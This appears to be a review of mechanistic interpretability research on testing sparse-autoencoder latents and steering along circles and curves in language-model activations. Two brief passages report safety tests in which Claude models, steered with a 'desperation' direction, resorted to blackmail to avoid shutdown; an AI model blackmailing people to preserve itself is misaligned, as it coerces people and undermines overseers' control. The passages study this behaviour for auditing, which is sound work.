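If a direction is necessary for calling things pink, removing it should stop the model from calling them pink. If it is sufficient, adding it to an input with nothing pink should make the model call something pink. If it is specific to pink, neither change should affect much else.

Suppose the small network with directions $e$, $p$, $b$ and $f$ answers questions about an elephant in a text. It answers "pink" if the reading for pink is above 0.5 and "grey" otherwise. It answers in French if the reading for French is above 2. For a pink elephant in an English text, the activation is $2e + p$. The readings are 1 for pink and 1.68 for French, so the network answers "pink".

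- **Necessity:** The researcher ablates the pink direction by subtracting $p$. This leaves $2e$, and the network answers "grey".
- **Sufficiency:** The researcher starts from a plain elephant, $2e$, and steers by adding $p$. The network now answers "pink".
- **Specificity:** After the steering, the reading for elephant is still 2, because $p$ is at right angles to $e$. The reading for French rises from 1.2 to 1.68, so the network still answers in English. But if the researcher adds $2p$, the reading for French reaches 2.16 and the network answers "rose".

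The label "pink" passes all three tests at one strength and fails the specificity test at twice that strength. The results also depend on the input. The network might answer "pink" for flamingos because it has memorised their colour, so $p$ would be sufficient but not necessary. Necessity without specificity is weak evidence for a label, because ablating something the network needs for every answer would also stop it from answering "pink". Steering is a fairly weak test of sufficiency, because the rest of the activation remains and may contribute to the answer.

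### Scores used to pick latents

A dictionary has too many latents for researchers to run all these tests on each one. They usually pick candidates with a discovery score, which measures how closely a latent's activity tracks some behaviour across ordinary text. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested whether such scores predict the effects of steering and ablation. Their scores included correlations, rank tests, linear probe coefficients, and FDFI, a measure of importance that allows for dependence between latents. They tested GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on eleven tasks, including capital cities, arithmetic and indirect object identification.

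In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that FDFI ranked first hardly changed that probability. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the second ablation changed the activation only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

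A score could mislead if, for example, two numbers in an activation are always equal on ordinary text but the model's output depends only on the second. The first number would then predict the output perfectly, but steering it would change nothing. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an intervention moves activations in a direction in which the observed activations never vary, the observations alone can't determine even whether the effect is positive or negative. This is common in practice because the activations from a few prompts vary in only a few of their thousands of dimensions.

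Guo and colleagues propose using the model's gradient instead. If $F$ is the log-probability of the right answer and $\Delta$ is the change that the researcher makes to the activation, the predicted effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta \cdot \nabla F\big],$$

where $\nabla F$ records how fast $F$ rises with each number in the activation, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts. One backward pass through the model per prompt is enough to calculate this.

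A probe's prediction can differ from $\alpha$ for three reasons. The model's response may be curved, so the trend across prompts differs from the slope at any one of them. The latent's activity may vary with other parts of the activation that the intervention doesn't change, as in the example of the two equal numbers. In an ablation, the size of the change also varies between prompts and may be largest where the model is most or least sensitive to it. Guo and colleagues prove that the difference is exactly the sum of these three effects.

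For latents chosen by their probe coefficients, the coefficients typically implied effects 130 to 400 times as large as those a small amount of steering produced. The gradient matched the steering effects almost perfectly, but it has to for very small pushes, by definition, so ablations are a fairer test. When ablating a latent had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probes. The probes look worse than guessing because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no effect as wrong. These probes read only the last token, so they predict no effect for any latent that is active only earlier in the prompt.

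The gradient was also better than FDFI and the probe coefficient at picking the latent with the largest steering effect. In 28 comparisons among candidates that FDFI had selected, the gradient ranked that latent first 16 times, FDFI three times, and the probe coefficient once. The gradient's estimates became unreliable for large pushes. At five times a latent's highest recorded activation, they were off by more than half for most latents.

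Ablating a latent can have a large effect that contradicts its label. If someone had labelled the 23rd latent in the example "Turkish language", they would have expected ablation to make the word "Turkish" less likely, but ablation made it more likely. Guo and colleagues leave open whether the latents they select are necessary or sufficient for a behaviour.

### Connections to later latents

A latent affects the output through the parts of the model that respond to it, so its connections might help predict what steering will do. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) tested this idea in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of notes from Anthropic's interpretability team. The team asks readers to treat the notes as preliminary.

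Researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active latents that seemed to represent green. Both were most active on similar passages of code about the colour and directly promoted words for green. Inhibiting latent A changed nothing, but inhibiting latent B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red".

Latent A was linked to later latents for hex codes, which web pages use to specify colours, while latent B was linked to latents for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". Goel and colleagues therefore asked the model for the hex value of green. This time, inhibiting latent A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

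This example addresses a common objection to negative results, which is that a latent may represent something the model doesn't need for the inputs tested. On the grass question alone, latent A seems irrelevant. But its connections suggested an input on which the model would use it, and that prediction was correct. An ablation without effect is evidence only about the inputs tested. Researchers can at least use a label like "green in hex codes" to choose which inputs to test next.

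Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five similar latents. In each group, only one latent changed the model's answer when they inhibited it. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the rank $r$ of the right latent among $n$ as $(r-1)/(n-1)$, so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5. With only the passages that most activated each latent, Opus scored 0.457. Adding the words that each latent promoted lowered the score to 0.446, adding the connections instead lowered it to 0.381, and adding both lowered it to 0.355. In a group of four, 0.457 corresponds to an average rank of 2.4 and 0.355 to 2.1. Connections seem to help, but Opus still often picked the wrong latent, and ten groups is a very small sample.

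The same method may be useful for safety audits. Goel and colleagues examined several latents related to desperation in a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing someone. The model normally recognises that it is being tested and refuses. Only one latent had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than just discussing it, and it was the only one that led to blackmail when they steered the model with it.

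### Interpretable dictionaries and steering

People often expect a dictionary with clearer descriptions to be better for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tested this with 90 SAEs, covering three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. The researchers measured interpretability by SAEBench's rule. To measure steering, they increased a latent's activity while the model followed an instruction, and a judge model rated the result from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept ($C$), following the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean,

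$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}.$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. The score therefore combines sufficiency with some specificity, since an intervention that produces the concept but ruins the text scores zero.

Across the 90 SAEs, the two scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, for SAEs with about 50 active latents. For those with about 520 or 820, it was slightly negative but not distinguishable from zero.

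The average steering score was below 0.2 out of 2 for all three models, perhaps because many latents have little effect on the output. The researchers therefore selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next words. This raised the averages to between 0.29 and 0.40. Some of that increase may be luck, because they tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the best.

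After selection, interpretability no longer predicted how much an SAE's score had improved (correlation −0.07). The paper cites this as evidence that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the best latents. But the correlation uses percentage improvement, and an SAE that steers badly at first has more room to improve. Correlating interpretability with the final scores would test the claim more directly.

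### Latents that miss similar texts

Descriptions and scores can also miss cases where a latent should activate but doesn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often this happens in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent and asked it to write ten more like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. For example, a latent that activates on passages about watermelons should also activate on a new sentence about a watermelon-eating contest. They didn't use written descriptions, so a poor description couldn't lower the score.

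In a test of 2,061 of the roughly one million latents in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, most had high sensitivity. But among the 1,347 with an auto-interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages, including 23 that were active on no more than a fifth. The correlation between sensitivity and auto-interpretability score was only 0.24.

A latent could also get a low score because the new passages were bad imitations. To check this, Tian and colleagues showed people 62 passages that had failed to activate their latents, alongside passages that had activated them. The raters judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the activating ones, close to the 83% for real activating passages.

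Sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. These figures may be too high, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that often needed more context than a short passage provides. These exclusions removed 79% of the latents in the largest SAEs.

Low sensitivity makes ablations harder to interpret. Suppose a latent for harmful requests is active on only half of them. Ablating it can't affect the other half, because its value there is already zero, so the experiment would underestimate how much the model depends on recognising harmful requests. The toy SAEs with matching latents that never activated are an extreme case. Researchers should therefore report how often the latent was active on the test inputs and calculate the effect separately for the inputs where it was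 active.

### Pushes in random directions

A large enough push can sometimes change a model's output even when its direction is random. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), random directions, scaled to match the activity of real latents, changed the tone of a model's text in 5% to 10% of cases, depending on the layer. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model toward or away from social events in narratives, and a random direction lowered its measure of such events by 6.6 percentage points.

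Researchers can answer the objection by comparing the latent's effect with the effects of random directions of the same size. In the narrative experiment, steering toward social events raised the measure by 23.7 points relative to the random direction, and steering away lowered it by 17.8. But the researchers used only one random direction, so the experiment doesn't show how much the effects of random directions vary. *Many Are My Names* used 50 random directions at each layer, and none reproduced the effect of certain latents that made the model take on its Assistant persona.

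Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, compared how much different steering interventions damage unrelated tasks. They picked three latents in Qwen3-1.7B with labels about philosophy of mind, an AI's disclaimers about itself, and wonder. The model could still write a recipe for tomato soup when they suppressed any one of these, but when they suppressed all three, it sometimes kept the layout of a recipe and filled it with meaningless codes, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+".

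They then tried 50 random directions, at a strength that changed the activation's length and direction about as much as suppressing the three latents did. The codes appeared in 6 of 2,400 texts, compared with 7 of 72 when they suppressed the latents. The random pushes still reduced the variety of words by about a third. In Gemma-2-2B, the researchers amplified three latents and counted texts that were obviously broken, such as those that repeated one word six times in a row. On unrelated tasks, amplifying the latents broke 58.3% of the texts, compared with 1.7% for random pushes of the same size.

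So the size of the push doesn't explain the damage. The labels don't explain it either, because we wouldn't expect a soup recipe to depend on latents for philosophy, disclaimers and wonder. Together, the three latents fail the specificity test, even though each passes it alone on these tasks at the same setting.

A label can also fail when the intervention strength changes, as "pink" did in the small network. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen inhibited a Gemma latent whose label was about disclaimers. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, as expected from the label. But the share written as a collective "we" also rose from 6% to 100%, while the text stayed fluent. When they tested 50 latents in Qwen for similar switches, they found no other clear case, partly because the text had usually already broken down at the strength where its style changed. They recommend testing each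 latent at several strengths, in combination with other latents, and against matched random directions.

### Counterweights and backup components

An ablation can also understate a component's importance. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that later layers partly compensated when researchers ablated an earlier one in factual recall experiments. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation on ordinary text after ablating single attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. The compensation was incomplete and noisy, but it tended to hide the importance of the heads that mattered most by other measures.

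In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that when a model compensates for the loss of a main component, the compensation comes from components that were already working against it, which they call counterweights, rather than from backups that switch on. Suppose a neuron adds 5 to a model's score for "true", and a later neuron responds by subtracting 3. Ablating the first neuron also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 5, and the later neuron looks like a backup even though it added nothing to the score.

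To test this, they asked four language models whether statements were true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the difference between the two answers. The researchers set these neurons to various values $v$ and described each setting as a dose,

$$\text{dose} = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta},$$

where $m$ is halfway between the neuron's values for the two statements and $\Delta$ is its value for the partner minus its normal value. A dose of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the difference between the statements, and −1 gives the neuron its value for the partner. For example, if a neuron is at 6 for a true statement and 2 for its partner, then $m = 4$ and $\Delta = -4$. Setting the neuron to zero, a common form of ablation, is a dose of −2, which goes well past the value for a false statement. Researchers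 who ablate this way may think they are removing a signal when they are reversing it.

If backup components switched on only after a failure, their contributions would stay flat until the signal became weak and then rise. Instead, the contributions changed roughly in a straight line between doses of 1 and −1:

$$\text{contribution} = \text{own} + \gamma \times \text{dose}.$$

Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. Of 81 later directions that the main neurons could affect, 52 were counterweights, with a negative $\gamma$, 16 reinforced the signal, and 13 had no reliable slope. Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, all as counterweights.

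The evidence comes mostly from one task with one-word answers, and the researchers had picked directions that promote or suppress words about truth, so it doesn't rule out real backups elsewhere. It does suggest varying the strength of an intervention instead of only deleting a component, because researchers can't tell a counterweight from a backup with a single deletion. They can also ablate several components together, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did when they found that three latents mattered jointly.

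Even with a complete account of the counterweights, the neuron in the example has two defensible measures of importance. It contributes 5 directly, but removing it changes the answer by only 2. A map should make clear which measure it shows.

### Statistical guarantees

Many of these results depend on few prompts or latents, and researchers often look at results as they arrive. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) shows how to calculate reliable error margins for such experiments. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and chooses a score $Y$ between 0 and 1, such as whether ablating "pink" changes the answer to "grey". The claim is then about the average of $Y$ over all those inputs and interventions.

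If the researcher fixes the number of tests $n$ in advance, the observed average is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For 1,000 tests and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.043. For ten independent tests it is 0.43, so by this simple rule, ten groups are far too few to establish the improvement from 0.457 to 0.355 that Goel and colleagues reported. Comparing the methods group by group would give a narrower margin.

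This guarantee doesn't hold if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. The average fluctuates as results come in, so each check is another chance to stop at a misleading value. With an ordinary 5% significance test and ten evenly spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it approaches 100% as the number of checks grows.

Asiaee's solution is to use a margin that holds at every check simultaneously. One way is to divide the allowed error among all possible stopping points, giving the $n$th a share of

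$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}.$$

These shares add up to $\delta$, because $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$. Using $\delta_n$ instead of $\delta$ widens the margin after 1,000 tests from 0.043 to 0.095, but the researcher can now stop at any time.

A more efficient method imagines a gambler betting against each possible value $m$ of the true average. The gambler starts with 1 and after $n$ tests has

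$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \big(1 + c_t (Y_t - m)\big),$$

where the gambler chooses each stake $c_t$ before seeing the result $Y_t$. If $m$ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore rule out every $m$ against which the gambler has made that much. When the results vary little, the gambler wins quickly against wrong values, so fewer tests are needed.

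Asiaee applied both methods to GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification. Restoring the circuit's 13 heads in a corrupted run recovered about 97% of the normal behaviour. The betting method needed 102 tests to establish that the true figure was at least 90%, compared with 1,875 for the simpler method.

The choice of interventions mattered even more than the method. Asiaee also tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits, by swapping some of their hidden values between images. One version matched the original network 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% when the chance was 50%. A faithfulness score of 99% therefore means little unless the researcher reports how strong the interventions were.

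Searching through many latents produces false alarms, as does searching through many projections for a circle. The simplest correction divides $\delta$ by the number of latents. Because the margin depends on the logarithm of $\delta$, correcting for 32,000 latents makes it only about twice as wide.

Researchers may also want to concentrate on the interventions that seem most likely to expose a map's failures. Asiaee allows this if they give those interventions less weight in the average, so that the result still describes the original range of interventions. This can help find failures, but in Asiaee's tests a good explanation took longer to confirm.

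The guarantee covers only the score, which can still be misinterpreted. Asiaee cites a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues, who showed that patching part of an activation can appear to locate the cause of a behaviour when the effect actually comes through a normally dormant pathway. This can happen when an intervention pushes the model's state outside its normal range, and running more tests would only measure the misleading effect more precisely.

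## Interventions along curves and circles in activation space

Steering a latent tests one direction, but the hypothesis that a model represents weekdays on a circle covers all seven days, their order and the positions between them. Researchers test it by moving an activation along the proposed shape and checking whether the model's answers change to match.

### The circle of weekdays

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, appear to have run the first such test on a language model's concepts. They first had to define when a two-dimensional feature is more than a combination of two one-dimensional features. A feature splits into two if its coordinates vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or if its parts never occur together, as with breeds of dog. A circle meets neither condition. However we rotate the axes,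 knowing the first coordinate narrows the second to at most two values.

Engels and colleagues grouped the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE into 1,000 clusters and scored each cluster on both criteria. The clusters for weekdays, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. But GPT-2 can't use its circles for arithmetic. On questions such as "Two days from Monday is", it got 8 of 49 right for weekdays and 10 of 144 for months, about as many as guessing would. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143, so they intervened on those two models.

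They took the activation at the word "Monday", reduced it to five principal components, and fitted a linear probe that sends day number $\alpha$ to the point

$$\big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\big).$$

To change Monday to Friday, the researchers inserted the two coordinates for Friday and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. The model should then answer "Sunday". In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about Friday, so two coordinates were nearly enough to specify which day the question was about.

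A probe fitted to a circle might have created the circle, so a repeat of the test at layer 8 of Mistral used the plane that the SAE clusters had identified. The score was the model's preference for the original answer over the new one, so a lower score means a more effective intervention. At layer 8, where both probes were fitted, the SAE plane was slightly less effective than the ordinary probe (−2.01 versus −2.58). When the same probes were used at layer 6 without refitting, the SAE plane was much more effective (−2.32 versus 0.03).

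They also tried 100 angles at radii from 0 to 2 in Mistral, and concluded that the angle determines which day the model uses. This confirms that each place on the ring stands for its day, but it is weaker evidence about the order of the days, because substituting the point for Friday could work with any seven distinguishable points, however they were arranged. If Karkada and colleagues are right about how text shapes these activations, there should also be a fainter ring that each week goes around twice, which puts the days in the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. A useful control would be to fit the probe to that ring and intervene again. If this did not change the model's output, we would have better evidence that the calendar ring is special.

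The positions between days have even less support. Engels and colleagues found that activations for phrases such as "very early on Monday" lay toward Sunday, and those for phrases such as "very late on Monday" lay toward Tuesday. They plotted these positions but did not write them into the model to test whether it would treat them as times of day.

### August plus six is fourteen

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked what month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does not rotate half a turn around a circle of months, as a model with such a circle could.

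Distributed alignment search with linear maps showed where the model combines the two inputs, the starting month and the number of months. Just before the MLP at layer 18, swapping either input at the last token gave the expected answer more than 95% of the time. Just after the MLP, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swaps of the answer began to work. Yet a probe couldn't reliably find a circle of answers at that token until layers 22 to 25.

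They then copied states between different kinds of question. When they copied the state for "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying the state for "six months after August" into an addition problem tended to produce 14 or sometimes 114. This worked in over 60% of cases, and it never made the model more likely to name a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, so they would be the same point on a circle of months, but the copied states produced different numbers.

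The sum lies on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The numbers 14 and 24 fall at the same point on the circle with period 10, but other circles separate them. Most of this representation of the sum is written by 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Zeroing them cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the others in the layer left it at 86%. Probes trained on plain addition could also steer answers about months, hours and weekdays, but only when Feucht and colleagues multiplied the circles' normal radius by ten, which takes the model far from its usual states.

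This result doesn't refute the earlier experiment. Engels and colleagues used other models and intervened at the word for the day. Feucht and colleagues also found a circle at that word, in every layer. A model that converts "August" to 8 must first read "August", so replacing the month there changes the answer whether the model then calculates by rotation or by addition. The intervention confirmed that the circle identifies the input, but the model could still do the calculation elsewhere, using a representation with another shape.

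### Counting characters on a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives much more detailed evidence of a model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, computing with a curve. In some documents, such as old emails, every line breaks before it exceeds a fixed width. To predict the break, a model has to count the characters so far in the line, infer the width from earlier lines and judge whether the next word fits. Counting characters is awkward because tokens vary in length. When the researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

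The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, even though a linear probe predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. Six dimensions account for 95% of the variance in these averages. Ten latents from a large dictionary each cover part of the curve. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters, and the next from about 45 to 65. Rebuilding the activations from these ten alone gives nearly the same curve, so the dictionary and the curve describe the same states.

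The curve makes it easy to compare the count with the width. An attention head compares two vectors by their dot product, after multiplying each by a table of weights. In a simplified version, each character turns a unit vector by an angle $\varphi$, so that a count of $i$ lies at angle $i\varphi$ and a width of $k$ at $k\varphi$. If the head's weights turn the count forward by another $\epsilon$ characters, the dot product is

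$$\cos\big((k - i - \epsilon)\varphi\big).$$

Over a range of less than a full turn, the dot product is largest when exactly $\epsilon$ characters remain, whatever the width. If both numbers lay along a straight line, the dot product would be proportional to $ik$, which grows without peaking as the end of the line of text approaches.

Haiku has heads that do roughly this. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for each count and each width and compared their directions. In the residual stream, the directions for equal counts and widths were the most similar, but their cosine similarity reached only about 0.25. After multiplication by the head's weights, the highest similarity was close to 1, and each count best matched a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. One head alone would not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but the outputs of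 several heads with different offsets add up to a curve that does.

To test whether the model uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues removed the curve's dimensions from an early layer. This greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. They also changed the count in a prompt where the line had 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum":

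$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c,$$

where $a$ is the activation and $\mu_c$ is the average activation at count $c$. Changing $c$ changed whether the model broke the line, even when they restricted the change to six dimensions. They got similar results when they changed the number of characters remaining. They also found strings of characters that capture the attention of the counting heads and disrupt the model's sense of its position, which they compare to visual illusions.

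The interventions tested positions along two curves, although the finer intervention used a single prompt. The evidence for the rotation comes from the heads' weights. For the last step, deciding whether the next word fits, the characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary between "fits" and "doesn't fit" predicts real line breaks with a score of 0.91, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. This is good evidence that the arrangement would make the decision easy, but like other decoding evidence, such as a probe's accuracy, it doesn't show that the model decides this way.

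### Repairing a shape

If a model computes with a circle or a helix, making that shape cleaner might improve its answers. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. When asked which month falls up to 95 months ahead, the model got 36.3% right. They then trained a small set of additional weights to bring the activations at layer 18 closer to perfect circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, without using the model's answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, about the same as the 71.9% from training on the answers directly.

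Training toward the circles must have changed something that the circles don't show, so the improvement is weaker support for them than it appears. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved circles from the trained model into the original one, accuracy rose to just 37.3%, and copying a random subspace of the same size had just as little effect. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement.

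Earlier results suggest one possible explanation. Feucht and colleagues found that when Llama answered questions about months incorrectly, it had often computed the right sum but failed to convert it to a month. For "twenty months after October", for example, it might reach 30 but not June. Cleaner circles for the numbers would do little to fix that conversion.

The line-breaking task had a similar outcome. Todd and colleagues found a helix of character counts in Llama, and removing its three dimensions increased the model's errors, while removing three random dimensions did not. Llama's line breaks missed the target by 13.5 characters on average. Training toward a perfect helix reduced the average error to 7.3 characters, but copying in the improved helix reduced it only to 12.9. So a shape can be necessary for a task even if its imperfections cause few of the model's mistakes.

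### Straight and curved paths

Ordinary steering moves the activation in a straight line, so it leaves any curved shape. Take two points 120° apart on a circle of radius one, $(1, 0)$ and $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. Their midpoint is $(\tfrac14, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{4})$, and its distance from the centre is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{3}{16}} = \tfrac12.$$

On a unit circle, the midpoint between two points separated by an angle $\theta$ is $\cos(\theta/2)$ from the centre, which is 0.90 for neighbouring weekdays but only 0.22 for Monday and Thursday.

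The midpoint of Monday and Thursday points halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. If the model's output depended only on the angle, moving the activation in a straight line from Monday to Thursday would take it through the days in order, though at an uneven speed. This can fail if the output also depends on the radius, or if the real curve bends out of the plane.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight paths with curved ones. They gave Llama 3.1 8B addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. For each possible answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28 over the prompts with that answer, then drew a smooth curve through the averages in the natural order. They drew a second curve through the model's average output probabilities, using the square root of each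 probability so that they could sensibly compare distributions by ordinary distance.

They then replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points between two averages. Probability moved smoothly from each day to the next along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and unrelated words at times became more likely than any single day. The first two columns of numbers measure how far the outputs were from the curve of normal outputs, so lower is better. The last two show the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve.

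| Task | Straying, curved path | Straying, straight path | Correlation, distance along curve | Correlation, straight distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

These numbers are less conclusive than they look, because a model with no calendar structure could produce the same pattern. Such a model could store the seven days along seven perpendicular directions of equal length and always be certain of its answer. A straight path from Monday to Thursday would stay equally far from Tuesday and Sunday, so the answer would jump from Monday to Thursday. A curve drawn through the averages in calendar order would pass through Tuesday because the researcher chose that order. The distances along the two curves would match perfectly, since every step on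 each curve has the same length. The same results would hold for any other order of the days, as long as both curves used it.

A researcher could check for this by drawing both curves through the same shuffled order and repeating the analysis. Until then, the straight-line distances are perhaps better evidence about order, because they don't depend on a choice of curve. The correlation of 0.89 for weekdays suggests that days close together in the week have similar activations. The correlation for ages is 0.36, which is much weaker evidence.

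Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards from a path along the output curve, searching a 32-dimensional space for activations that would make the model produce it. For weekdays, the activations they found fitted the original activation curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The figures were similar for months and letters, but only 0.47 and 0.24 for ages. This is stronger evidence because they searched for activations that would produce the chosen outputs and still found ones near the original curve, though the fit was far from exact.

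Layer 28 is ten layers after the layer where Feucht and colleagues saw the same model add its numbers. The model has nearly finished computing the answer by then, so it isn't very surprising that the answer's geometry resembles the output's. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments manipulate the output directly and that intermediate variables still need testing.

In a further experiment, they tested whether two coordinates can be controlled separately, which can't be tested on a one-dimensional curve. They gave the model random walks on a five-by-five grid of words, fitted a surface to its activations, and moved along one coordinate of the surface at a time. The predicted position moved along the matching axis of the grid and hardly changed along the other, which supports the claim that the two coordinates are separately controllable.

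They also trained a small network to predict video of a car climbing out of a valley. When they steered it along a fitted curve, the predicted frames showed the car moving smoothly uphill, whereas steering along a straight line produced a blurred car that then jumped to its destination. The reported correlation of 0.99 between the two sets of distances is weaker evidence here. The researchers computed the network's "output" probabilities for each position from the distances between its activations and their averages, so the two sets were not independent.

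### Moving a mean without changing the spread

*The Shape of Beliefs* used a task with two variables, so researchers could check whether changing one disturbs the other. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. Its activations traced one curve as the mean varied from 300 to 700, with a standard deviation of 100, and another as the standard deviation varied from 20 to 200.

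The researchers then tried to move the model's predictions from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. Pushing in a straight line toward the average activation for 700 produced the right mean but made the spread far too wide. Following the curve instead kept the spread much closer to 100. A version that used a family of probes also preserved the spread, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

A test of the mean alone would not have detected the difference. For example, an equal mixture of the two original distributions also has a mean of 500, but its standard deviation is $\sqrt{100^2 + 200^2} \approx 224$, and it produces values close to 500 only about a seventh as often as the intended distribution.

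However, a straight push that leaves the curve may still put the model in a state it uses on its own. In another experiment, the numbers in the list suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700. The model's predictions quickly shifted to the new mean, but their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. So the model makes broad predictions on its own when the evidence changes. A straight push may move it off the curve for one fixed spread and into these uncertain states. That would be only a failure of specificity, because the push would change the spread along with the mean. The steering experiments targeted only the mean, so plots support the curve for the spread, but no matching intervention does.

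### Emotions and their arrangement

For emotions, the evidence for single directions is much stronger than the evidence for the map. Sofroniew and colleagues (April 2026) steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its directions for particular emotions and reported changes in its behaviour. For instance, steering it toward desperation made it more likely to resort to blackmail in a test scenario, which supports the claim that the model uses the direction for desperation.

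They also described how the directions are arranged. Roughly, one main axis runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and another from calm to intense, much as in psychologists' maps of human emotions. They found this arrangement by comparing the directions with one another, and steering with a single direction doesn't test it. Pushing the model toward desperation could have the same effect wherever "desperate" was on the map. Barenholtz found that even averaged word vectors carry a good deal of information about which emotion a story describes, so text statistics alone might produce a similar arrangement.

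To test a map's arrangement of emotions, a researcher could swap neighbouring ones, such as fear and anxiety, and check whether this changes the model's behaviour less than swapping distant ones. They could also move gradually from despair to contentment along the pleasantness axis and check whether the behaviour passes through states that people would place in between.

### States the model never enters

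Interventions along these curves and circles usually put the model in a state that no input produced. Todd and colleagues cite Grant and colleagues (2026) for the concern that such states can fall outside the model's natural range. Grant and colleagues accept that some departures are harmless because later layers don't use the dimensions in which the state is unusual. Other departures can activate dormant pathways, as Makelov and colleagues had shown for patching.

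Suppose a model represents weekdays on a circle of radius one and has a neuron that activates when the radius falls below 0.3, indicating that the text mentions no day. Moving the activation in a straight line from Monday to Thursday reduces the radius to 0.22 along the way, which activates the neuron. The model might then output that the day is unknown. A researcher could conclude that the neuron takes part in weekday arithmetic, even though it is inactive on every real question about weekdays.

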